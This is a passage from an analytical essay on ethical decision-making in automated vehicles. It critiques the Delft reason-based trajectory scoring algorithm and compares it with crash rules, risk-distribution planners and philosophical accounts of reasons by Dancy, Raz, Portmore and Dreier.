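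Suryana and colleagues compared four trajectories, three that overtake the cyclist with a small, medium or wide gap and one that stays behind her. When the reasons of the driver, cyclist and lawmaker had equal weight, the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. The small gap also ranked first when the weights favoured the driver, but the wide gap ranked first when they favoured the cyclist, and staying behind ranked first when they favoured the lawmaker. Small changes in the weights could change which trajectory was chosen.

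The procedure was meant to make the car respond to everyone's reasons, but it selected the pass that came closest to the cyclist, the most vulnerable person, against the experts' view that her safety comes first. Suryana and colleagues reply that the framework doesn't endorse breaking traffic law and only exposes the tension between the parties' reasons. That reply is fair if a person reads the scores and then decides, but in the thesis the scoring is part of the control system, and the planner executes the trajectory with the highest total score.

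### Why the closest pass came first

Staying behind does badly because two of the three scores, the driver's and the cyclist's, fall with the time the car spends close to the cyclist. This assumption is plausible for the driver. For the cyclist, Suryana and colleagues cite a field test in which riders sped up and left less space beside them when a car followed them for a long time. This is better evidence than an expert's guess that being followed is stressful. But it counts against following closely, and none of the four trajectories keeps the car at a comfortable distance behind the cyclist.

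The preference for the small gap comes largely from the shape of the curves. Suppose, for illustration, that the thresholds are those of the supervision algorithm and that the cyclist rides 2.5 metres from the centre line. At the moment the car is beside her, the scores for three possible passes are:

| Centre of the car | Distance from cyclist | Cyclist | Lawmaker | Driver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
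| On the line | 2.5 m | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 1 m past it | 3.5 m | 0.41 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 2 m past it | 4.5 m | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

The distances are between the centres of the car and the cyclist, so the closest pass leaves little more than a metre between the cyclist and the side of the car. Passing two metres further away raises her score by 0.16 but lowers the lawmaker's by 0.33. The widest pass therefore gets the highest total score only if her score is given about twice the weight of the lawmaker's.

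The medium-gap pass never scores highest, whatever the weights, because both curves flatten out as the scores fall, and a weighted sum of such curves is always highest at one end of the range. The simulation results fit this pattern. Suryana and colleagues plot which trajectory scores highest at each combination of weights, and they describe areas for the small gap, the wide gap and staying behind, as well as ties, but none for the medium gap. The inability to choose this compromise is a serious defect in an algorithm designed to balance people's reasons. A curve that fell slowly at first and then steeply would allow the algorithm to choose it.

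Changing the constants can reverse the result even when the weights stay equal. Suppose the cyclist is satisfied at 4.5 metres, and her score falls five times as fast below that distance ($k = 1$). Her scores for the three passes become 0.14, 0.37 and 1.00, and the averages become 0.71, 0.73 and 0.89, so the widest pass now wins easily. Equal weights are therefore not a neutral starting point, because the constants also determine how much each party's score influences the result.

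Averaging over time also makes a close pass look harmless. If a trajectory lasts 20 seconds and the cyclist's score is 0.33 for three seconds and 1 for the rest, her average is 0.90. The Munich planner avoids this by using the highest risk at any moment. Suryana notes in the thesis that designers could combine the scores over time differently, but keeps the plain average.

### The balance term

Ignoring a party's reasons would violate the tracking condition, so Suryana and colleagues added the balance term to discourage it. The term compares the weights $w_i$ with an ideal distribution $w_i^*$, which is normally an equal share for each of the $n$ parties:

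$$B = \left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i - w_i^*)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i^*)^2}}\right) \cdot \min_i \frac{w_i}{w_i^*}$$

The bracket shrinks as the weights move away from the ideal. The last factor depends on whichever party has the smallest share of its ideal weight, and it is zero if any party has no weight. With equal weights, $B$ is 1.

For a driver's weight of 0.6 and weights of 0.2 for the cyclist and the lawmaker, Suryana and colleagues report a $B$ of 0.487. The printed formula gives a different answer. The weights differ from one third by 0.267, 0.133 and 0.133, so the upper square root is 0.189. The lower one is 0.577, and dividing gives 0.327. The smallest share of an ideal weight is 0.2 ÷ 0.333 = 0.6. Therefore

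$$B = (1 - 0.327) \times 0.6 = 0.404$$

The reported figure of 0.487 probably comes from leaving out the division by 0.577, since (1 − 0.189) × 0.6 = 0.487. The thesis chapter, which follows a later conference version of the paper, repeats both the formula and the figure.

The discrepancy doesn't affect which trajectory the car chooses, because once the designers have fixed the weights, $B$ multiplies every trajectory's weighted sum by the same number. If two trajectories have weighted sums of 0.80 and 0.70, their totals are 0.32 and 0.28 with the formula's value, or 0.39 and 0.34 with the reported one. The order is the same with either value, and would be the same without $B$.

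Suryana and colleagues write that changing a decision may require designers to update the balance term, $B$, as well as the weights. This is a mistake, since no positive value of $B$ can change how the trajectories rank. $B$ matters only if somebody compares totals across different weightings or with a fixed pass mark. For example, if designers required a total of 0.7 and the driver's weight was 0.6, even a trajectory that satisfied everyone perfectly would fail, with a total of 0.404. If one party's weight is zero, all the totals are zero and the algorithm cannot choose between trajectories.

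The balance term also applies the same penalty whether a designer gives a weight of 0.6 to the cyclist or to the driver. Anyone who thinks the cyclist should count for more has to change the ideal weights $w_i^*$, and so has to make the ethical choice that the balance term was supposed to constrain.

A useful safeguard would take each party's score into account. One simple option is to multiply the average of the three scores by the lowest. For the passes in the table, this gives 0.26 for the closest, 0.30 for the middle one and 0.36 for the widest, so the car would choose the pass that leaves the cyclist the most room. This is only a sketch, but unlike the published term, it penalises trajectories that score poorly for any one party.

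### Who sets the weights

Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not determine which weights are ethically appropriate or whether they should change with the situation. They suggest that future research could derive the weights from data.

The expert interviews show how difficult that would be. Of the 17 experts who ranked the three parties' aims, 12 put the cyclist first and 5 put the lawmaker first. If each party's weight is its share of first-place rankings, the cyclist has 0.71, the lawmaker 0.29 and the passenger zero. The cyclist then has 2.4 times the lawmaker's weight, which is enough to give the widest pass in the table the highest weighted sum. But the passenger's zero weight makes $B$ zero, so all the totals are zero.

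Alternatively, each first place could earn two points and each second place one. The weights are then 0.57 for the cyclist, 0.29 for the lawmaker and 0.14 for the passenger. The cyclist counts for only 1.9 times as much as the lawmaker, and the closest pass scores highest by a narrow margin. Both methods are reasonable ways to turn a ranking into weights. However, the experts wanted the cyclist's safety to come first outright, and neither method ensures that. A ranked list of rules, like Censi and colleagues' rulebooks, could do so. Suryana says nobody has yet built the experts' order into the algorithm or tested it there.

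A manufacturer has a commercial reason to favour the passenger's time, so a regulator would be a better choice to set the weights. Suryana and colleagues hope regulators could use the scores when approving a new vehicle, without access to the company's source code. An inspector could check whether the car's choices match its declared weights, or work backwards from a choice to the weights that would explain it.

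Inferring the weights from the car's behaviour gives only a rough answer. In the example with three passes, an inspector who sees the car choose the closest pass learns only that the cyclist's weight is less than about twice the lawmaker's, and many weightings fit that description. The inference also depends on the thresholds and on $k$. A company could announce equal weights, choose curves under which a close pass carries almost no penalty, and still satisfy an inspection of the weights alone. Regulators would therefore have to approve the curves too.

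### Whether a lawmaker is an affected party

The cyclist and the passenger experience the manoeuvre, but the lawmaker is no worse off when a car crosses a line on an empty road. A contractualist would therefore say that the lawmaker has no complaint, though the people the line protects, such as a driver approaching from beyond a bend, may have one. The tracking condition, by contrast, allows the lawmaker's reasons to count.

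Including the lawmaker can distort the result in two ways. If the authorities painted the line partly to protect cyclists from hurried overtaking, the cyclist's safety is counted twice, and one of those counts weighs against giving her more room. If they painted it to protect oncoming drivers, the score should depend on whether anyone might be coming. But the formula gives a car one metre past the line a score of 0.82 whether the road ahead is straight and empty or disappears over a hill. The paper on the supervision algorithm acknowledges that its thresholds don't capture how drivers judge visibility in hilly terrain or the safety of passing when there is oncoming traffic.

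A designer could replace the lawmaker with the possible oncoming driver and score that person's risk. The car would then cross the line where it could see far enough ahead and otherwise wait. However, a line may also reflect facts that the car cannot observe, such as a hidden driveway or a history of crashes, and it has the authority of a public decision. These reasons support obeying the line by default, rather than giving the law a one-third share that a few seconds of waiting can outweigh.

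Suryana and colleagues concede that some people, such as police officers, may regard compliance as all or nothing, so that crossing the line slightly is as much a breach as crossing it completely. All three passes in the table then score zero for the lawmaker, and the widest has the highest average. The widest also has the highest average if the law permits the manoeuvre, because all three passes then score 1 for the lawmaker. One of the experts interviewed for the thesis said that in the United Kingdom it is legal to overtake a cyclist riding at less than 10 mph, and 5 km/h is about 3 mph. In this example, the closest pass has the highest average only because the formula counts the breach as worse the further the car moves away from the cyclist.

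### Tests with people

Both algorithms have run only in simulations of one car and one cyclist. Suryana and colleagues list dense traffic and negotiation with several road users as future work. They also want to find out whether people feel a car is responding to their reasons.

The thesis also includes studies with people, but they evaluate other systems. One uses interviews with 103 Tesla drivers whose cars steer and brake under their supervision. Drivers did not necessarily feel less safe when the software failed to brake or change lanes as they wanted, but they always reported feeling unsafe and trusting it less when it failed to do what they expected in a dangerous situation. This suggests that failing to follow someone's reasons matters more in some situations than in others, which a plain average over time does not reflect.

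Another study had drivers in a simulator either apply force to the steering wheel at the same time as the software or take turns with it. Participants felt more in control and understood the car better when they and the software steered together. But those who reacted later also reported a stronger feeling of control, so the feeling is an unreliable sign that a person could intervene in time.

The participants in both studies were all drivers, and none were asked to judge the four trajectories. Researchers could test the cyclist's formula without much difficulty by having volunteers cycle on a closed track while a car passes and follows them at various distances, then comparing their ratings with the formula's scores. With the supervision algorithm's constants, the formula predicts that the volunteers will rate a pass at two metres only slightly better than one at half a metre.

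## How the two kinds of framework differ

The Delft scoring algorithm is a weighted sum, like an ordinary cost function, so a reason-based framework might differ from a harm-minimising rule only in vocabulary. One way to find out is to compare which action each procedure selects and how it does so.

*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) describes a moral theory in terms of which properties of the options matter in a given context and which sets of properties outweigh others. A difference in either can produce disagreement about the crossing case, in which braking endangers the pedestrian, swerving left endangers the cyclist, and swerving right into the van mainly endangers the occupant.

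### The verdicts side by side

| Procedure | Group | Choice | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest expected deaths | Rules | Left | Everyone's risks add up |
| Complaints, added in full | Reasons | Left | Everyone's complaints add up |
| Altruistic valence profile, pedestrian ranked first | Reasons | Left | The highest-ranked person's claim decides |
| Occupant first | Rules | Brake | The occupant's risk comes before all others |
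| Duty of care and RSS | Law | Brake | The car may not bring new people into danger |
| Rulebook with collisions the car causes ranked first | Law | Brake | Causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it |
| Fewest expected deaths, pedestrian at half weight | Risk | Brake | Whoever creates a danger should bear more of it |
| Complaints, compared with braking | Reasons | Brake | Braking is the baseline |
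| Fewest expected deaths, cyclist protected | Rules | Van | The cyclist is uninvolved and the occupant is not |
| Maximin | Rules | Van | Only the worst-off person's chances count |
| Munich formula, equal weights | Risk | Van | Unequal risks carry a penalty |
| Complaints, compared with the lowest available risk | Reasons | Van | The strongest single complaint decides |
| Delft experts' order | Reasons | Van | Unprotected people come before the occupant |

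The rule of fewest expected deaths, maximin and the Munich formula all use the same nine probabilities and differ only in how they combine them. Adding the probabilities sends the car towards the cyclist, while giving priority to whoever is in most danger sends it into the van.

Only the occupant-first rule makes the car brake on the basis of the probabilities alone. The other procedures that lead to braking also use another fact. The duty of care, the rulebook and the complaints measured against braking all depend on the cyclist and the occupant being safe if the car stays in its lane, while the half weight depends on the pedestrian having ignored the signal.

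Crash rules and reason-based procedures can each produce all three manoeuvres, so nobody could tell from this one emergency which kind of framework a car was using. Dietrich and List discuss a more general version of this problem, in which two theories permit and forbid the same actions for different reasons. They cite Derek Parfit, who argued that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantian ethics and Scanlon's contractualism recommend largely the same actions.

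### Where the procedures differ

| | Crash rules | Risk distribution | Reason-based frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information used | Chances of death or injury in an emergency | Chances of injury on every trajectory | Also delay, fear, law and responsibility |
| Whose interests count | People the car might hit, and its occupants | Road users near the car | In the Delft version, also lawmakers |
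| Adding burdens | Usually | Yes, with a penalty for inequality | Contractualists compare them singly; the Delft formula adds them |
| Result besides a choice | A total or a minimum | Each person's risk | Each party's complaint or score |
| What counts as a mistake | A wrong estimate or calculation | Also an unfair distribution | Also an overlooked reason, or a right choice for a wrong reason |

Planners that distribute risk share features with both kinds of framework. Like most crash rules, the Munich planner considers only physical harm when it compares people's interests. A close pass that frightens a cyclist affects the planner's risk terms only if it also raises her risk of injury. But like a reason-based framework, the planner runs on every journey and keeps track of each person's share of the risk.

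The two kinds of framework do not divide neatly by whether they add up effects on different people. Maximin, a crash rule, never adds people's risks together, whereas the reason-based Delft formula adds the parties' scores. A contractualist would object to the Delft formula, as to harm minimisation, because a large enough benefit to the driver can outweigh a loss to the cyclist.

The two kinds of framework differ most clearly in what they count as a mistake. Suppose a car follows a rule to minimise expected deaths, estimates every risk correctly and hits a cyclist. Under that rule, the car made no mistake, even if the cyclist has a good objection. Under a reason-based framework, the designers may have overlooked an objection she could have raised. A car can also fail under this framework by doing the right thing for the wrong reason, for example if it leaves cyclists room only because it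 has learned to react to reflective jackets.

Testers have to change the reasons and see whether the choice changes too in order to detect failures of this kind. *CARE Drive* proposes such a test for vision-language models, which process images and text together and could be used to choose manoeuvres. The testers write human reasons into the model's instructions and vary how soon an oncoming vehicle would arrive, whether anyone is following, and how long the car has waited behind a cyclist. The length of the wait should not affect a choice made by a rule about expected deaths.

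### Conflicts where hardly anyone will die

In everyday traffic, every option carries a risk of death close to zero. Suppose that overtaking a slow cyclist adds 1 in 10 million to the probability that somebody dies, and saves the passenger ten minutes. A car designed only to minimise expected deaths would stay behind the cyclist, because passing adds risk. If its designers treat such tiny risks as equal, the rule no longer distinguishes between following the cyclist and any of the ways to pass. Neither version gives any weight to the passenger's time, the cyclist's comfort or whether passing means crossing a solid line.

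The designers could add delay to the formula, but they would then have to decide how much weight to give it relative to deaths, and they could not derive that weight from the aim of minimising deaths. They would also need weights for obeying the law and for the cyclist's comfort.

A regulator can still use expected deaths to compare speed limits for a whole fleet, but has to decide how much delay to accept for each life saved. Himmelreich thinks a whole city or society has to agree on how to answer such questions, because they concern everyone in it and range from single crossings to the design of the traffic system.

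Reason-based frameworks have an advantage here because they at least include the considerations that people disagree about, but including them does not guarantee a sensible balance. With equal weights, for example, the Delft scoring algorithm ranked the pass closest to the cyclist first.

### Whether reasons are a cost function under another name

A sceptic could accept these differences and still say that reasons are only extra terms in a cost function. A planner compares a finite list of trajectories, so if a framework ranks them consistently, a programmer can give the best one a cost of 0, the next a cost of 1, and so on. A car that minimises this cost will do what the framework recommends. Even the contractualist's comparison of complaints can be expressed this way, with the strongest complaint against each manoeuvre as its cost.

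Philosophers call the general version of this move "consequentialising" a theory. Douglas Portmore's recipe in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) is to take whatever the theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and treat it as relevant to how good the outcome is. A ban on endangering uninvolved people, for example, becomes an enormous penalty for endangering them. Portmore argues that the recipe works for any plausible theory. James Dreier makes a stronger claim, in a passage that Schroeder quotes in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, calling the original theory and its translation "notational variants" of each other.

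Reasons can be translated into costs without being utilitarian. A utilitarian counts only well-being and counts everyone's equally, while a cost function can also penalise a broken promise or a redirected danger. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, translates in the other direction, rewriting utilitarianism as a theory of reasons. Every pleasure an act causes is a reason for it, every pain is a reason against it, and the agent adds them up. Because the translation works both ways, it is no better evidence that reasons are really costs than that costs are really reasons.

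A single ranking also cannot reproduce every pattern of choice. Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest never takes the biggest piece of cake. If the host offers a big, a medium and a small piece, she may take the medium one. If the big piece is gone, the medium piece is the biggest, so she has to take the small one. No fixed ranking of the pieces produces both choices.

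Complaints can also make the choice between two manoeuvres depend on whether a third is available. Suppose that hitting the van in the crossing case gives the occupant a 0.22 risk of death instead of 0.18. The strongest complaints are 0.29 against braking, 0.24 against swerving left and 0.22 against swerving right, so the car swerves right and hits the van. Now suppose that a wall blocks the way to the left. The pedestrian's lowest available risk rises from 0.01 to 0.10, her complaint against braking falls to 0.20, and the car brakes. A cost function that scores each manoeuvre only by the risks it creates cannot reproduce this change, because neither braking nor hitting the van has become more dangerous for anyone.

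It is debatable whether this counts in favour of complaints. The pedestrian's complaint was stronger at first only because the car could have saved her by endangering the cyclist, and she may never have been entitled to that. A programmer can also remove the difficulty by making the whole list of options an input to the cost function. Dietrich and List point out that if each option's description includes its entire context, a ranking can represent any set of verdicts. The sceptic's claim is then true of every possible program, so we learn nothing specific about reasons from it.

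### Reasons that change with the context

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that a consideration can count for an act in one context and against it, or not at all, in another. In Berker's example, my having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason for me to return it to you, but arguably not if you stole it. Dancy also denies that reasons necessarily combine by simple addition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains the vocabulary used with this view. An enabler is a background condition that lets something count as a reason, and a defeater stops it from counting. Intensifiers and attenuators make a reason stronger or weaker. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), an earlier version of the Delft interview study, reports that one expert would accept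 overtaking the cyclist if the opposite lane were empty. On Dancy's view, the empty lane may be an enabler that lets the passenger's hurry count as a reason to overtake, rather than a further reason itself. With fixed weights, being late adds the same amount to the case for overtaking whether the lane is empty or disappears over a hill.

Opponents of Dancy reply that people can often write such conditions down. A programmer could count the passenger's hurry as a reason only when the car's sensors detect enough clear road, or treat "being late with a clear road ahead" as a single reason. Either version fits into a cost function whose weights depend on the situation.

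Dancy's full position is more radical, because it implies that no finite formula describes how reasons combine, and so that no programmer could write one. Berker argues that this position undermines itself. He compares it to a physics in which the force between two particles depends on every other particle and no formula describes how the forces combine. In such a physics, nobody could say what a single force was, and he thinks the same would be true of a single reason. If his criticism is sound, engineers lose little by settling for conditions they can write down.

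The Delft scoring algorithm keeps some of this context-dependence. In Suryana and colleagues' formula, the time spent following the cyclist counts against the car only while the car is close to her, so closeness works as an enabler within her score. But the weights of the parties are fixed, so context does not change how much each party's score counts.

The supervision algorithm does change a weight, because it can lower the penalty for entering the forbidden lane once any party's score drops below 0.7. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* notes that a lower threshold would delay the search for a new path, while a higher one could make the car search too often. By the driver's formula, a threshold of 0.5 would make the car wait about 1.7 seconds longer. A clear view of the road might make it acceptable to cross the line, but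 a few seconds of impatience do not. None of the algorithm's three scores measures how clear the view is.

### Reasons that exclude other reasons

Some considerations should sometimes be left out of a decision. In *Practical Reason and Norms*, Raz (1999) analyses a rule as a reason to do what it requires, combined with an "exclusionary" reason not to act on some of the competing reasons. One of his examples is Colin, who has promised to consider only his son's interests when choosing a school. If Colin paid for a private school, he could not afford to write his book. That might otherwise lead him to choose a state school, but his promise excludes this reason, however much the book matters to him.

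A rule that excludes some reasons from consideration can still be overridden. Heuer (2023) stresses in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* that obligations can be defeated and need not be especially strong. For example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch gives way if an elderly relative urgently needs help.

Traffic law can work similarly. Suppose that a ban on crossing the line excludes the passenger's hurry but not the cyclist's safety and comfort, and that a planner gives these invented scores:

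| | Lawmaker | Driver | Cyclist | Average of all three | Average without the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Overtake | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The car overtakes if the driver's score counts and otherwise stays behind. But if the car had to follow so closely that the cyclist's score fell to 0.4, the average for staying behind, excluding the driver's score, would be 0.70, and the car would overtake for the cyclist's sake. An outright ban on crossing the line would stop it from overtaking even then. The principles of D'Amato and colleagues are structured similarly to Raz's rules, since under them saving time never justifies breaking an explicit traffic rule, but avoiding an imminent collision can.

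Fixed weights cannot reproduce this pattern. A heavier weight on the law would count against the cyclist's reasons as well as the driver's, and a zero weight on the driver would exclude the passenger's hurry even where overtaking is legal. A programmer could instead set the driver's weight to zero only where the law forbids the manoeuvre. In the Delft scoring algorithm, however, this would reduce every total to zero, because of a balance term meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone's reasons. If Raz is right, a car sometimes has to ignore someone's reasons in order to respond properly to a rule.

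Some philosophers, including Noam Gur, doubt that it is reasonable to exclude valid reasons completely. This doubt is serious when delay is dangerous, as when a passenger is having a stroke. Designers who adopt Raz's approach must therefore specify which reasons each traffic rule excludes, and "hurry" is too vague a description.

### Where a weight comes from

Suppose two manufacturers give a cyclist's safety the same weight. One derived the weight from injury research and discussed it with cyclists, while the other chose it because customers disliked slow journeys. Their cars drive identically, but only the first manufacturer has a good answer for a cyclist who asks why the car passed so close.

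Dreier might say that the two formulas are equivalent whatever their history. As Schroeder presents Dreier's argument, calling one outcome better than another means little more than that we should choose it, so theories with the same verdicts and internal structure differ only in their labels. Schroeder objects that moral theories also try to explain why acts are right or wrong, and that restating a theory in consequentialist form can lose its explanation. He cites Frances Kamm's view that people are inviolable, meaning that their status makes it impermissible to treat them in certain ways. A cost function can penalise each violation, but reducing the number of violations is not the same as respecting that status.

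Knowing why a weight has its value also lets engineers judge whether it suits a new situation. This matters because two cars that behave identically in every test may still behave differently on the road. For example, better studies of cyclists could correct the supervision algorithm's 8-metre threshold, but it is much less clear what evidence would correct its unsourced constant $k$.

This defence of reasons works even if the software uses fixed weights, because it concerns how the people who chose the weights justify them. It therefore does not show that the car itself responds to reasons. The defence also applies to an ordinary cost function. If the designers can justify every weight to the cyclist, they can give her at least as good an answer as they could with a reason-based framework.
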